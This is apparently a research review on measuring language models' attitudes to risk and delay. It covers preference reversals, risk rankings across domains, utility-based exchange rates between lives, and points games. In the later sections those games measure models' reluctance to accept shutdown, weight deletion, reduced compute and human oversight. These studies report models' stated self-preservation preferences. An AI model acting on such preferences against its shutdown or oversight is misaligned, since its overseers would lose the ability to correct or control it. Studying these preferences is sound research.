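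The post, which describes the work as unfinished, offers several explanations. Asking for a price may draw attention to the size of the prize, as psychologists have proposed for people. The models may also have learned the pattern from published examples of preference reversal. Unusual gambles would help test the second explanation, because a model would be less likely to recognise the experiment.

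Results can also depend on whether a model is asked for a selling price or a buying price. People usually ask more to sell something than they would pay to buy it. Tak and colleagues found the opposite in Qwen3, whose selling prices were lower than its buying prices. A certainty equivalent from a selling price could therefore make Qwen3 look more cautious than one from a buying price. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may have taught them to name fair prices instead of trying to profit.

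### The missing test for delayed payments

Shubatt and Yang tested whether people's preferences reverse between choosing and valuing delayed payments, and the same design could be used to test language models. Participants chose between a smaller, sooner payment and a larger, later one, and also stated what each was worth today. They chose the sooner payment most of the time but, on average, valued the later one more highly.

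A version for language models could offer $80 in 30 days or $120 in 245 days. Someone with a discount rate (k) of 0.0025 per day values both at about $74 today. In separate sessions, the researcher would ask the model to choose between the payments and to name the sum today that is worth as much as each one. If the model usually chooses the $80 but names a higher sum for the $120, its choices imply a k above 0.0025, but the order of its valuations implies a k below 0.0025.

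The researcher should also find each payment's present value by choice titration and compare the resulting k with the one from direct valuation. Some pairs should have an obvious answer, such as $80 in 30 days against $70 in 60 days, to check that the model handles delay correctly. Presenting the options in both orders would reveal position effects. About 400 answers per question would give each frequency a margin of error of roughly five percentage points.

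To help explain any reversal, a researcher could also ask how long the model would wait for $120 instead of receiving $80 in 30 days. If its answers agreed with its choices, as people's did in Shubatt and Yang's experiment, the reversal would probably be due to the difficulty of converting a delayed payment into a sum today. The model's choices would then be the better guide to its patience.

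## One measurement, several domains: money, medicine, navigation and human lives

If a researcher asks about money with one kind of question and about medicine with another, a difference in the answers could come from the domain or from the format. Using the same method and changing only what is at stake avoids this problem. Several teams have done this, or nearly this, for attitudes to risk. They found that models often keep much of their ranking relative to one another across domains, but the strength of their preferences depends on the domain and the prompt. For patience, no published study appears to have fitted a discount rate for lives or health in a language model.

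### A drone, a patient and a portfolio

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, gave three tasks to six models and 100 people. In the navigation task, the participant steers a drone across a grid of 10 rows and 20 columns. Walls block the way, and an unseen wind pushes the drone along its row. In the triage task, a simulated patient's vital signs change over nine to twelve updates, and the participant assigns one of five levels of urgency, from 1 (needs life-saving treatment immediately) to 5 (not urgent). In the investment task, the participant sees recent prices for three assets and divides money among them. Each model completed each task 100 times.

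A model can act boldly because it misjudges the danger or because it accepts the danger. To separate the two, Sun and colleagues also asked for a rating of the danger from 0 to 100 in every trial. They sorted the decisions in each task into five categories, from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (boldest), and fitted an ordered logistic regression to each model's trials:

log-odds of P(Y ≤ c) = θ_c − βx

Here Y is the category of the decision, c is a category from 1 to 4, and x is the danger rating divided by 100. The four thresholds θ set how cautious the model is at a given rating. The slope β measures how its caution changes as the rating rises. It was negative for every model and task, which means that all the models were more cautious at higher danger ratings.

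The fitted curve gives an expected category at each danger rating. Sun and colleagues averaged this category over all ratings from 0 to 100 and used the result as the model's risk attitude. A model whose expected category falls in a straight line from 4 at a rating of 0 to 2 at a rating of 100 scores 3. A model whose expected category falls in a straight line from 5 to 1 over the same range also scores 3, but it reacts twice as strongly to danger.

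These scores have no common unit, because a 3 in triage is a level of urgency and a 3 in investment is a mix of assets. The experiment can therefore show whether models keep their rank across tasks, but not whether a risk parameter stays the same.

### How one model lowers the correlation

The table ranks the models from most cautious (1) to boldest (6). Triage and investment share a column because every model had the same rank in both.

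| Model | Navigation | Triage and investment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 | 4 |
| Qwen3 Max | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 6 |
| Grok 4 | 6 | 1 |

Five models ranked in the same order in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the boldest in navigation but the most cautious in the other two.

Sun and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that compares the models two at a time. Six models form 15 pairs. A pair agrees if the same model is more cautious in both tasks, and tau is the number of pairs that agree minus the number that disagree, divided by 15. For triage and investment, all 15 pairs agree and tau is 1.00. For navigation and triage, the five pairs that include Grok 4 disagree and the other ten agree, so tau is (10 − 5)/15, or 0.33. Without Grok 4, the remaining ten pairs all agree and tau is 1.00. Spearman's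 rank correlation, which gives more weight to large changes in rank, is only 0.14 for navigation and triage with all six models.

Sun and colleagues removed Grok 4 after seeing the results, and their main claim about stable ranks is based on the other five models. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the agreement among those five. Three random orders of five models have a 1 in 14,400 chance of all matching, and dropping whichever of six models fits worst raises that chance to at most 1 in 2,400.

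The removal matters more for anyone who wants to use the result. A developer who had tested the six models only on triage and investment would have picked Grok 4 as the most cautious, but it took more risk than any of the others when flying the drone. Its ranks on the first two tasks gave no sign that it would be an exception.

Grok 4's noisy answers might have justified excluding it in advance, but a rule about noise would not obviously have removed Grok 4 alone. At similar danger ratings, it made its most common decision in only 66% of triage trials and 78% of navigation trials. In the investment task, this figure was 97%, higher than for four of the other models, yet Grok 4 ranked the same there as in triage. Qwen3 Max's danger ratings in navigation varied about twice as much as Grok 4's under identical conditions, but Qwen3 Max kept its place among the other five.

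### Danger ratings, walls and slopes

The navigation measure may explain part of the reversal. Sun and colleagues count moves up or down as cautious corrections and moves toward the goal as bold ones. But the wind pushes the drone left or right, which moving up or down cannot correct. Vertical moves are mainly useful for getting around walls, so a pilot who finds a short route may look bold. The timing of the danger rating also differs. In navigation, the model rates the danger after the flight, when it has seen how often it crashed, while in the other two tasks it gives the rating by the time it decides.

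The agreement among the other five models could also come from how they use the rating scale, rather than from a shared risk attitude. Suppose two models assign every patient the same urgency, but one rates every patient's danger 20 points higher. When the higher-rating model gives a patient 60, the other gives that patient 40, so the higher-rating model assigns less urgency at a rating of 60 than the other model does. It therefore looks bolder, although the two make identical decisions. A model that habitually gives high ratings would look bolder in all three tasks. Sun and colleagues have released their trial data, so other researchers could test this by comparing the models' decisions under the same conditions without using the ratings.

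The models' slopes ranked in a different order on different tasks. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model's average caution is a property of the model, while its sensitivity to danger depends partly on the task. In practice, the two are hard to separate. Suppose one model's expected category falls from 3.8 to 1.8 as its danger rating rises from 0 to 100, and another's falls from 5 to 1. The first has the lower average, 2.8 against 3, and so ranks as more cautious. At a danger rating of 90, however, the first model is bolder, with an expected category of 2.0 against the second's 1.4.

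The 100 people ranged from very cautious to very bold, while the six models fell within a narrow range. Sun and colleagues do not report how closely people's rankings matched across the three tasks, so the experiment does not show whether the models were more consistent than people.

### Five kinds of risk in one questionnaire

Psychologists built the Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale, or DOSPERT, because people who take risks in one part of life are often careful in another. Respondents rate how likely they would be to do things such as move to a new city, lend out a month's salary or cheat on an exam. The items cover social, recreational, financial, health and ethical risks.

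In *Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models*, Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2024) gave a version with ten items per domain to twelve models, all now several generations old. They converted the ratings to a score for each domain. A model that answers "extremely unlikely" to everything scores 20, one that always answers "not sure" scores 60, and the maximum is 100.

| Domain | Lowest score | Highest score |
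|---|---|---|
| Social | 52 (Gemma 2 9B) | 74 (moonshot-v1) |
| Recreation | 52 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 82 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) |
| Finance | 36 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 80 (Llama 3.2 3B) |
| Health and safety | 20 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 52 (Llama 3.2 3B) |
| Ethics | 20 (five models) | 28 (Vicuna 7B) |

The direction of the answers changes with the domain. Ten of the twelve models leaned toward taking social risks, and all twelve leaned against health risks. But the items are not equally dangerous. Smoking a pack of cigarettes a day is more dangerous than asking for a raise, so the difference does not show that the models are more averse to health dangers than to embarrassment. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) describes a 30-item version in which the researchers asked a Qwen model to rate both how likely it was to do each thing and how risky the thing was. Zeng and colleagues' scores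 use only the likelihood ratings.

The models' order was more stable across domains than the direction. When the twelve models are ranked by their published scores, the correlation is 0.91 between finance and health, 0.74 between finance and recreation, and only 0.27 between finance and social risks. If two rankings of twelve models were unrelated, their correlation would be above 0.59 or below −0.59 about one time in twenty.

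These correlations are much higher than those between Ouyang and colleagues' bet, list of gambles and investment, none of which exceeded 0.21 even though all three tests were about money. The difference may be due to a shared format, since all the DOSPERT items use the same five-point scale and a model that tends to give high ratings will score high in every domain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest financial score of the twelve models here, yet in the bet it staked more on average than any of the other 49 models, so whether it appears cautious or bold about money depends more on the question than on the domain.

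Five models have the minimum score on the ethics items, so these items are of little use for ranking the models. Zeng and colleagues therefore wrote 106 further items about dishonesty, broken rules and bad manners. ERNIE 3.5, which had the minimum score on the ten original items, scored 32 on the new ones, on a scale that starts at 14. Three GPT models that had scored slightly higher than ERNIE on the original items scored between 16 and 22. So the ranking changed within a single domain when the researchers changed the items and widened the rating scale from five points to seven.

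DOSPERT scores are stated preferences, and a model may behave differently in a task where it has to take the risks it has rated.

### Budgets for money, other people and food

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, an early attempt to use one method for several goods, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) had GPT divide budgets between two options as prices changed. They did this in four domains: risk, time, sharing with others and food. They used four indexes to score how closely the choices matched those of someone who maximises a stable utility function.

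One of these indexes, the critical cost efficiency index, measures how much a model's purchases contradict each other. Suppose a model has 100 points to spend on meat and vegetables. When a unit of meat costs 1 and a unit of vegetables costs 2, it buys 20 of meat and 40 of vegetables. When the prices swap, it buys 40 of meat and 20 of vegetables. Each time, the other basket would have cost only 80 points. If more food is always better, no stable preference can explain both purchases. The index falls from 1 to 0.8 because the model could have saved 20% of its budget.

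Mazeika and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models can choose rationally in small, constrained tasks. But a high score in every domain would not show that a model has the same attitude to risk in each, because the index tests only whether some utility function fits the choices in a domain. Someone who insures against every loss and someone who ignores risk completely can both score 1. Comparing domains also requires estimating the curvature of the utility function in each.

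### A gamble with lives and a gamble with dollars

The logarithmic curves in *Utility Engineering*, a·ln(N) + b for N units of a good, seem to offer such a comparison. Suppose that this formula is right for both dollars and lives, each with its own a and b, and that a model faces an even chance of getting 1 unit or 100 units. The expected utility is

½(a·ln 1 + b) + ½(a·ln 100 + b) = a·ln 10 + b

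which is exactly the utility of 10 units. The values of a and b make no difference, so the gamble is worth $10 if the good is dollars and 10 lives if the good is lives. The average outcome is 50.5, so this chooser is very risk-averse in both domains. It would rather save 11 people for certain than take an even chance of saving 1 or 100.

But this conclusion assumes that the model follows expected utility, which means that it values a gamble at the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The curves come from choices between guaranteed outcomes, such as saving 10 people in one country or 100 in another, and they predict choices between gambles only if that assumption holds.

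A model might not do this, even if the curves fit well. In Mazeika and colleagues' method, the distance between two utilities reflects how reliably the model prefers one outcome to the other. A model might nearly always choose two lives over one but sometimes fail to choose 102 over 101, because the difference is small compared with the total. Its fitted curve would then flatten as the number of lives grows. The same model might evaluate gambles by calculating the average number of lives, so that an even chance of 1 or 100 lives is equal to 50.5 for certain. In that case, the curve would describe how well the model tells numbers apart rather than its attitude to risk.

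Mazeika and colleagues directly tested whether models' choices fit expected utility. They presented gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, alongside ordinary outcomes and estimated each gamble's utility from the model's choices. They then compared this estimate with the average utility of the gamble's outcomes. The gap was smaller in larger models. They found the same trend for events whose probabilities the model had to estimate. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the average of the utilities of the individual candidates winning.

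This supports the use of expected utility for larger models in general, but Mazeika and colleagues do not report the gap separately for money, lives and other goods. The average gap could be small even if the match is good for dollars and poor for lives. A researcher could test this by asking a model to choose between an even chance of saving 1 or 100 people and saving 5, 10, 20 or 50 people for certain, then repeating the questions with dollars.

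The choice of goods also limits what the curves can show. For the exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues dropped any good whose fitted curve had a mean squared error above 0.05, and they do not name the goods they dropped. These may be the ones whose marginal value falls faster or more slowly than a logarithm implies. Dropping them is reasonable for calculating exchange rates, but the remaining curves cannot establish a common risk parameter.

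A good also passes the cut-off more easily if the model hardly responds to its amount. If a good's utilities at different amounts all lie within 0.4 of each other, even a flat line can fit them with a mean squared error of at most 0.04, so the good passes whatever the shape of its curve.

### From curves to exchange rates

If two goods have the same a, the exchange rate between them is

exp( (b₁ − b₂) / a )

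When a is small, the rate is very sensitive to b. On a utility scale from about −3 to 3, a gap of 0.23 between the two values of b gives a rate of about 1.3 if a is 1, and 10 if a is 0.1.

Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o's fitted utilities imply trading roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The same utilities rank lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. Asking the model directly about any such preference may produce a denial. The order of the countries is better supported than the figure of ten, because the figure depends on the slope of the utility curves as well as the gap between them.

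Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a model's utilities stayed similar when the questions changed in ways that should not affect the answers. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, changed the labels of the options and placed the questions after long stretches of software code. The utilities estimated for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across these changes.

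### The same choice in a news article and a school essay

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task surrounding the choice. They used 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in seven world regions, gains and debts from $1 to $100 million, animals saved, wars, cures, and some things that happen to the model itself. Five models compared every pair of outcomes in five contexts, either answering the question on its own or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The models could reason briefly before choosing, and each gave 122,500 answers in total.

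The broad order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed. The average rank correlation between two contexts was 0.96. But this figure owes much to easy comparisons, such as curing a disease against owing money. The correlations within each domain, averaged over the five models, were lower for human life:

| Domain | Average pair of contexts | Least similar pair |
|---|---|---|
| Human life | 0.88 | 0.71 |
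| Animals | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Outcomes for the model itself | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Money | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Power and resources for AI | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| World events | 0.96 | 0.92 |

About 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Mazeika and colleagues' checks relied on correlations over broad sets of outcomes, and such correlations can stay high even when the ranking of lives in different regions changes.

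Exchange rates between outcomes varied more across contexts. For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided one utility by the other in each of the five contexts, then divided the largest ratio by the smallest. The median was 2.47, ranging from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For rates between money and human life, the median was 1.89.

The 2.47 figure compares the two most extreme contexts for each pair of outcomes. Between two typical contexts, the factor was about 1.55. Sampling error also raises the 2.47 figure, because the largest of five estimates would exceed the smallest even if the model's preferences never changed. For about a tenth of the pairs, the factor was above 20. Many of these pairs may include an outcome with a utility close to zero, which makes any ratio unstable.

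Trhlik and colleagues write that the monetary equivalent of a life can nearly double from one context to another. This follows only if utility rises linearly with money, because their exchange rate is a ratio of utilities rather than of amounts. Suppose instead that utility is proportional to the logarithm of the number of dollars, so that $1 has zero utility, and that a life has the same utility as $1 million. If the life's utility rises by a factor of 1.89 while the utility of money stays the same, its monetary equivalent rises to about $220 billion. A modest change in utility can therefore correspond to a huge change in dollars, so neither the linear nor the logarithmic version gives a dependable price for a life.

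Trhlik and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to compare countries on traits such as beauty and democracy. Changing the context significantly altered the model's choices in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for changing the temperature.

It is less clear that the models were inconsistent. A model writing a school essay may choose the outcome that a teacher would expect the essay to favour, then choose differently for a Reddit post, even though its own preferences haven't changed. Trhlik and colleagues leave this open. Either way, the effect is the same for someone who relies on the model's choices. The bare question that most researchers use gave the second most unusual rankings of outcomes, after the Reddit post, so it was not a neutral average of the other contexts.

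### Patience about lives

All of these experiments concern risk or the relative value of outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues fitted discount curves only for money, although their method would also work for lives. *EconEvals* (2025), a set of economic tests for models, also measures patience with money, offering $100 now or a larger sum after one month to five years. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) reviews studies of models' time preferences, which cover questions about discounting, the value of travel time, and waiting for a financial reward. None of these sources provides a discount rate for lives or health.

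There are good reasons to expect a difference. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) points out that economists commonly discount the future, but that it is not obvious that moral value should shrink with time. On one view, future lives count as much as present ones. But people predict distant consequences less well, so a chooser who discounts future lives may doubt that the rescue will happen rather than value those lives less.

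A test could ask a model to choose between saving 100 people in ten years and saving a smaller number today, and vary the smaller number until the model switches. The prompt would have to state that both rescues are certain to succeed and that nobody can invest the money in the meantime. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a discount rate, k, of 0.0016 per day for Claude and Gemini on a questionnaire about money. A model that applied this rate to lives would switch at 100/(1 + 0.0016 × 3,650), or about 15 people saved today, while a model that did not discount lives would switch only at 100.

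*EconEvals* also gave models an interest rate and checked whether they could apply it correctly. A similar control would be useful here. In questions about saving lives, a researcher could tell the model to count everyone equally, regardless of when they live, and check that it then always saves the larger number of people.

The researcher would also need gambles over lives at a single date. If the model treats saving 100 people as less than about seven times as good as saving 15, it may prefer to save 15 today partly for that reason and partly because of the delay. Its k for lives would then be lower than its choices suggest.

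## Compute, oversight and shutdown as the stakes

Questions about dollars or lives usually involve outcomes for someone else, but several teams have asked language models about outcomes that would affect the models themselves, such as less computing power, human oversight, a shutdown or the deletion of their weights (the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run). The answers depend heavily on the format of the question. Most of these studies don't measure attitudes to risk or delay, and nobody appears to have fitted a discount rate to a model's choices about its own computing power or continued operation.

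### A game with points and pain

In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) designed a game that later researchers adapted. The model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. Its stated goal is to maximise points, but in the prompt, picking 3 also brings momentary pain, described by either a number from 1 to 10 or a label from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". The model can avoid the pain by picking 2, which earns one point less.

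Keeling and colleagues asked nine models each version of the question 50 times and fitted a logistic curve to the answers:

P(picks 3) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁x)))

Here x is the intensity of the pain. The switch point, −β₀/β₁, is the intensity at which the model picks 3 half the time. If β₀ is 6 and β₁ is −1.5, the switch point is 4, and the model picks 3 about 82% of the time at an intensity of 3 and about 18% of the time at an intensity of 5.

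Without any pain or pleasure in the prompt, all nine models picked 3 every time. Four of them clearly switched away from 3 in at least one version of the game. One version offered pleasure for picking 2. GPT-4o switched when the pain was given as a number but not when it was described in words. Cohere's Command R+ gave up the extra point to avoid "extremely intense" pain but went back to picking 3 when the pain was "excruciating". Keeling and colleagues suggest that some models misunderstood the order of the labels. If so, a model's answers could differ between numbers and words even if its preferences were the same.

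### Shutdown, oversight and deletion

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, replaced the pain with five outcomes that could plausibly matter to a model. In a sixth version, picking 2 earned the model free time. Each outcome had a scale from 0 to 10, but the scales measured different things:

| Outcome | What increases from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|
| Shutdown | Length |
| Human oversight | Length |
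| Loss of recent capabilities, such as internet search | Length |
| Free time | Length |
| Deletion of the model's weights | Probability, from 0 to 100% |
| Reduction in GPU power (the chips that run the model) | Severity |

Only the deletion scale varies a probability, so it alone provides direct evidence about risk attitude. Four scales vary how long an outcome lasts, which provides indirect evidence about patience. No scale varies the delay before an outcome begins.

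Eight models and six outcomes make 48 pairs. Mikaelson and colleagues collected 50 answers from each model at every level of each scale, then sorted the pairs by the size and shape of the change in the answers:

| Class | Pattern | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Large, smooth change | 1 | 2.1% |
| Threshold | Medium or large change, usually at one point | 4 | 8.3% |
| Weak | Statistically significant change that fits neither pattern above | 17 | 35.4% |
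| None | No change that passes these tests | 26 | 54.2% |

They count the adaptive and threshold pairs as coherent trade-offs, which gives five of 48, or 10.4%. Counting the pairs in their detailed results confirms both this figure and the 54.2% with no trade-off. (Their introduction gives 8.3% for coherent trade-offs, which matches the threshold pairs alone.)

The "weak" class includes some very large changes, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers, which ranged from 0% to 100% as the loss of capabilities grew longer. A pair counts as adaptive or threshold only if the share of the model's main answer never moves in the wrong direction between neighbouring levels. Sampling error makes this rule hard to satisfy. If a model's true chance of picking 3 falls from 90% to 88% between two levels, 50 answers at each level will show a rise about a third of the time. A model with a stable preference and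 a gradual curve would therefore often fail, so 10.4% probably underestimates how common orderly trade-offs are.

The 54.2% is also not a rate of incoherence. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the same answers at every level of every scale. A model that always picks 3 may be following the instruction to maximise points, or may value one point more than anything on the scale. Its preference is consistent even though it has no switch point in this game.

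### Different stakes, different rankings

The switch points show whether the same models are the most reluctant to accept each outcome. These are the results for the four models that responded to the most outcomes, leaving out free time:

| Model | GPU power | Oversight | Capabilities | Shutdown | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 2.3 | 7.3 | 6.3 | −5.6 | 3.9 |
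| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6 | 8.5 | 5.2 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5 | 16.4 | No significant effect | 16.0 | 12.3 | 4.1 |

A lower number means that the model gave up the extra point sooner. Of the four models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it up soonest to protect its GPU power but latest to avoid deletion. A model's response to one threat would have been a poor guide to its response to the other. Four models are too few to establish a general pattern, and many of the curves behind these numbers were irregular.

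The switch points outside the scale are extrapolations. GPT-5's values above 10 mean that it still usually picked 3 at the worst level. GPT-4o's value of −5.6 means that it usually avoided 3 even at level 0, where no shutdown would follow. The fitted curve gives GPT-4o only about a 10% chance of picking 3 at level 0, although it always picked 3 in the game by Keeling and colleagues when the prompt mentioned no penalty. GPT-4o seems to have reacted more to the mention of a shutdown than to how long the shutdown would last.

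Mikaelson and colleagues also tested whether models avoid these outcomes because they would earn fewer points later. They repeated the game but told the models it was the final round. If future points were the only reason to avoid shutdown, the models should have stopped avoiding it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's switch points changed little. Claude Sonnet 4.5's avoidance became stronger, and its switch point for shutdown fell from 3.0 to 0.9.

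GPT-5's response to losing capabilities was no longer statistically significant, which Mikaelson and colleagues interpret as partial support for the idea that models protect future points. But the fitted slope changed only from −0.20 to −0.16, and they collected 10 answers per level instead of the earlier 50. The smaller sample alone could explain the loss of significance.

### Fifteen outcomes in five formats

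Researchers who study models' preferences about themselves have used different questions, outcomes and models, so it is hard to tell why their findings conflict. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, kept the outcomes and models the same and varied only the format. The 15 outcomes included shutdown, weight deletion, less computing power, human oversight, repetitive work and losing memory between conversations. Hung asked eight models about each outcome in five formats:

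- **Forced choice.** The model chooses between two outcomes, as in Mazeika and colleagues' experiments.
- **Points game with numbers.** The model gives up points once the outcome reaches a certain level.
- **Points game with words.** The levels have verbal labels instead of numbers.
- **Exchange rate.** The model states the rate at which it would trade one outcome for another.
- **Self-prediction.** The model predicts which of two outcomes it is about to choose.

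Hung repeated the experiment five times and collected 11,400 scored answers. The formats score answers in different units, so Hung standardised each model's scores within each format. The results show which outcomes a model accepts more readily than others. Hung calls this pattern the model's profile.

The main analysis needed a score for every combination, so it excluded three models that gave too many unusable answers. Hermes 3.1 often ran out of space before answering, and Llama 3.1 70B also had some missing scores. Claude Opus 4.8 gave usable answers only 63% of the time and refused 18% of the time. When it gave an exchange rate, the rate was always zero. The main results cover only GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and may not apply to Claude.

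### How much depends on the format

Hung used generalisability theory, a statistical method for estimating how much a measurement would change under different conditions. Suppose several examiners mark the same students in several subjects. If every examiner gives one student a higher history mark than another, the difference comes from the students. But when examiners disagree about which student is better, their marks are a poor guide to what a new examiner would decide. The method estimates the size of each effect from the variance of the marks.

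In Hung's experiment, the models correspond to the students, the outcomes to the subjects and the formats to the examiners. Three estimates matter here:

| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between models' profiles that persist across formats | 0.0279 |
| Differences between models' profiles that change with the format | 0.1963 |
| Differences between repeated answers to the same question | 0.3279 |

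The share that depends on the format is

0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279) = 87.6%

The 87.6% is a share of the differences between models and excludes variation between repeated answers. Hung also ran 200 simulations in which each model had one fixed set of preferences that determined its answers in every format. Noise alone produced a share of 28% on average and at most 44%. So the format effect is real, though part of the 87.6% could be noise.

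The generalisability coefficient estimates how much of the variance in measured profiles comes from differences that persist across formats. With n formats and r repetitions of each question, it is

G = 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/n + 0.3279/(nr))

G is 0.051 with one format and one repetition, and 0.348 with five formats and five repetitions. Doubling the repetitions to ten in all five formats raises G only to 0.378.

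Researchers often want a coefficient of at least 0.80 before they use a measurement to decide about an individual case. If r stays at five, the ratio G/(1 − G) grows in proportion to the number of formats. It is 0.348/0.652 with five formats and has to reach 0.80/0.20, so the required number is

5 × (0.80/0.20) × (0.652/0.348) ≈ 37.5

In practice, that means 38 formats, assuming the new ones would differ from one another about as much as the existing five do. But forced choice and self-prediction produced almost identical rankings of the outcomes, with a correlation of 0.99 across the models' average profiles, and the two points games had a correlation of 0.86. The experiment may have had closer to three distinct formats than five, and more variations on those three would add little.

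The forced choices correlated at 0.01 with the numerical points game and −0.29 with the verbal one. Hung had to write new wording for the favourable outcomes in the verbal game and cannot rule out having scored some answers in the wrong direction. Such an error could explain the negative correlation, but not the near-zero one with the numerical game.

### How strong the evidence is

A model with stable preferences could still show some disagreement between these formats, because the questions are not fully equivalent. For example, it might prefer a one-day shutdown to losing half its computing power. But in the points game, it might take level 5 to mean 50 years on the shutdown scale and a loss of half on the computing scale. With the same preferences, it would then avoid shutdown at a lower level than it avoids losing computing power.

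This explanation casts only limited doubt on the 87.6%. If all the models interpreted the scales in the same way, the scales would shift all their profiles in the same direction, and Hung's calculation excludes shared shifts. The scales can raise the figure only if models interpret them differently. That is possible, since Command R+ seems to have ranked "excruciating" pain below "extremely intense" pain.

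The similarity of the models also makes the coefficient harder to interpret. Their average profiles correlated with one another at 0.62 to 0.95. When models have similar preferences, there are few lasting differences to detect, so even modest inconsistency gives a low coefficient. This similarity does not explain why the models' average rankings changed so much between forced choice and the points games.

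Standardising the scores removed each model's overall level, so a model that gives up the extra point at level 2 for every outcome would look the same as one that does so at level 8. Hung's results therefore cannot show whether models that are more reluctant overall in one format are also more reluctant in another. Standardising can also magnify small differences. Gemini gave an exchange rate of exactly zero 96% of the time, so its few other answers determined its profile in that format.

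However, the main result did not depend on any one format or model. Leaving out one at a time gave shares between 78% and 93%. The work still needs replication, because Hung carried it out alone during a short research sprint. All five formats measured stated preferences. Hung planned a sixth, in which the model would make choices within a task that had costs and rewards, but did not build it. The experiment kept the deployment context fixed, although Trhlik and colleagues found that context can also change a model's preferences.

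### Oversight was measured more reliably than compute

Hung also calculated a coefficient for each outcome. These are the results for the outcomes closest to the subject here:

| Outcome | Coefficient with five formats |
|---|---|
| Human oversight | 0.89 |
| Shutdown | 0.31 |
| Capability restriction | 0.23 |
| Timing of retirement | 0.09 |
| Weight deletion | 0 |
| Reduction in computing power | 0 |

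If one of the five models is more willing than another to accept human oversight, relative to the other outcomes, a new format would probably show the same difference. No such prediction is possible for computing power or weight deletion. Weight deletion had the largest format-dependent differences of all 15 outcomes. The models therefore differed considerably, but how they differed changed with the format, so a coefficient of zero does not mean that they were indifferent.

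The scales for four of the outcomes varied probability, delay, duration or a count instead of intensity. Hung does not name these outcomes, but the timing of retirement is the most likely to have varied delay. Leaving out these four reduced the format-dependent share from 87.6% to 77.7%. Preferences about risk and timing may therefore be even less consistent across formats than other preferences. However, a difference of ten percentage points in one small dataset is weak evidence.

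### Why a switch point is neither k nor γ

A switch point shows how much of an outcome a model will accept in return for one point. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, switches at a 45% chance of deletion. If it multiplies the loss by its probability, deletion is as bad for it as losing 1/0.45, or about 2.2, points. But it would also switch at 45% if deletion were only as bad as losing 1.5 points and it treated a 45% chance as if it were 67%. The same switch point therefore fits both a risk-neutral model and one that gives the risk too much weight.

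The value of 2.2 points also seems far too low for permanent deletion. The model may not believe the threat, or may treat it as part of a game.

The length of a shutdown has a similar problem. Suppose that each day of shutdown costs the model c points and that it discounts later days hyperbolically. A shutdown of T days then costs

(c/k) · ln(1 + kT)

or simply cT if k is zero. A model with c = 0.01 and no discounting would accept a shutdown of up to 100 days for one point. So would a model with c = 0.0144 and k = 0.01 per day. If the reward rises to two points, the first model would accept up to 200 days and the second up to 300. Varying the reward could therefore separate patience from dislike of a shutdown, if the points are equally valuable and each day of shutdown is equally bad apart from its delay.

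In the points game by Mikaelson and colleagues, however, avoiding the shutdown always means losing one point. The scale runs up to the longest shutdown imaginable but doesn't give any length in days. Without a unit of time, we can't calculate a discount rate from these answers.

### Gambles for computing power

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, came closest to measuring a risk parameter for computing power. They gave nine models a choice between a fixed number of tokens (a made-up currency, not pieces of text) and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes averaging ten tokens. In one version, the tokens had no further meaning. In another, they told the models that a higher final number would give the recipient more GPU cores, which would help it complete future tasks. In a third, they told the models that a higher final number would make the recipient's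 future responses more helpful and aligned.

This design keeps the gamble and format the same and changes only what the tokens bring. The fixed amounts rise in steps of one, so a model that accepts ten tokens instead of the gamble but refuses nine has an estimated certainty equivalent of 9.5. That value counts as risk-neutral, and lower values mean more caution.

The recipient mattered to some models even when the tokens had no further meaning:

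| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.1 | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6 | 7.8 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.5 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

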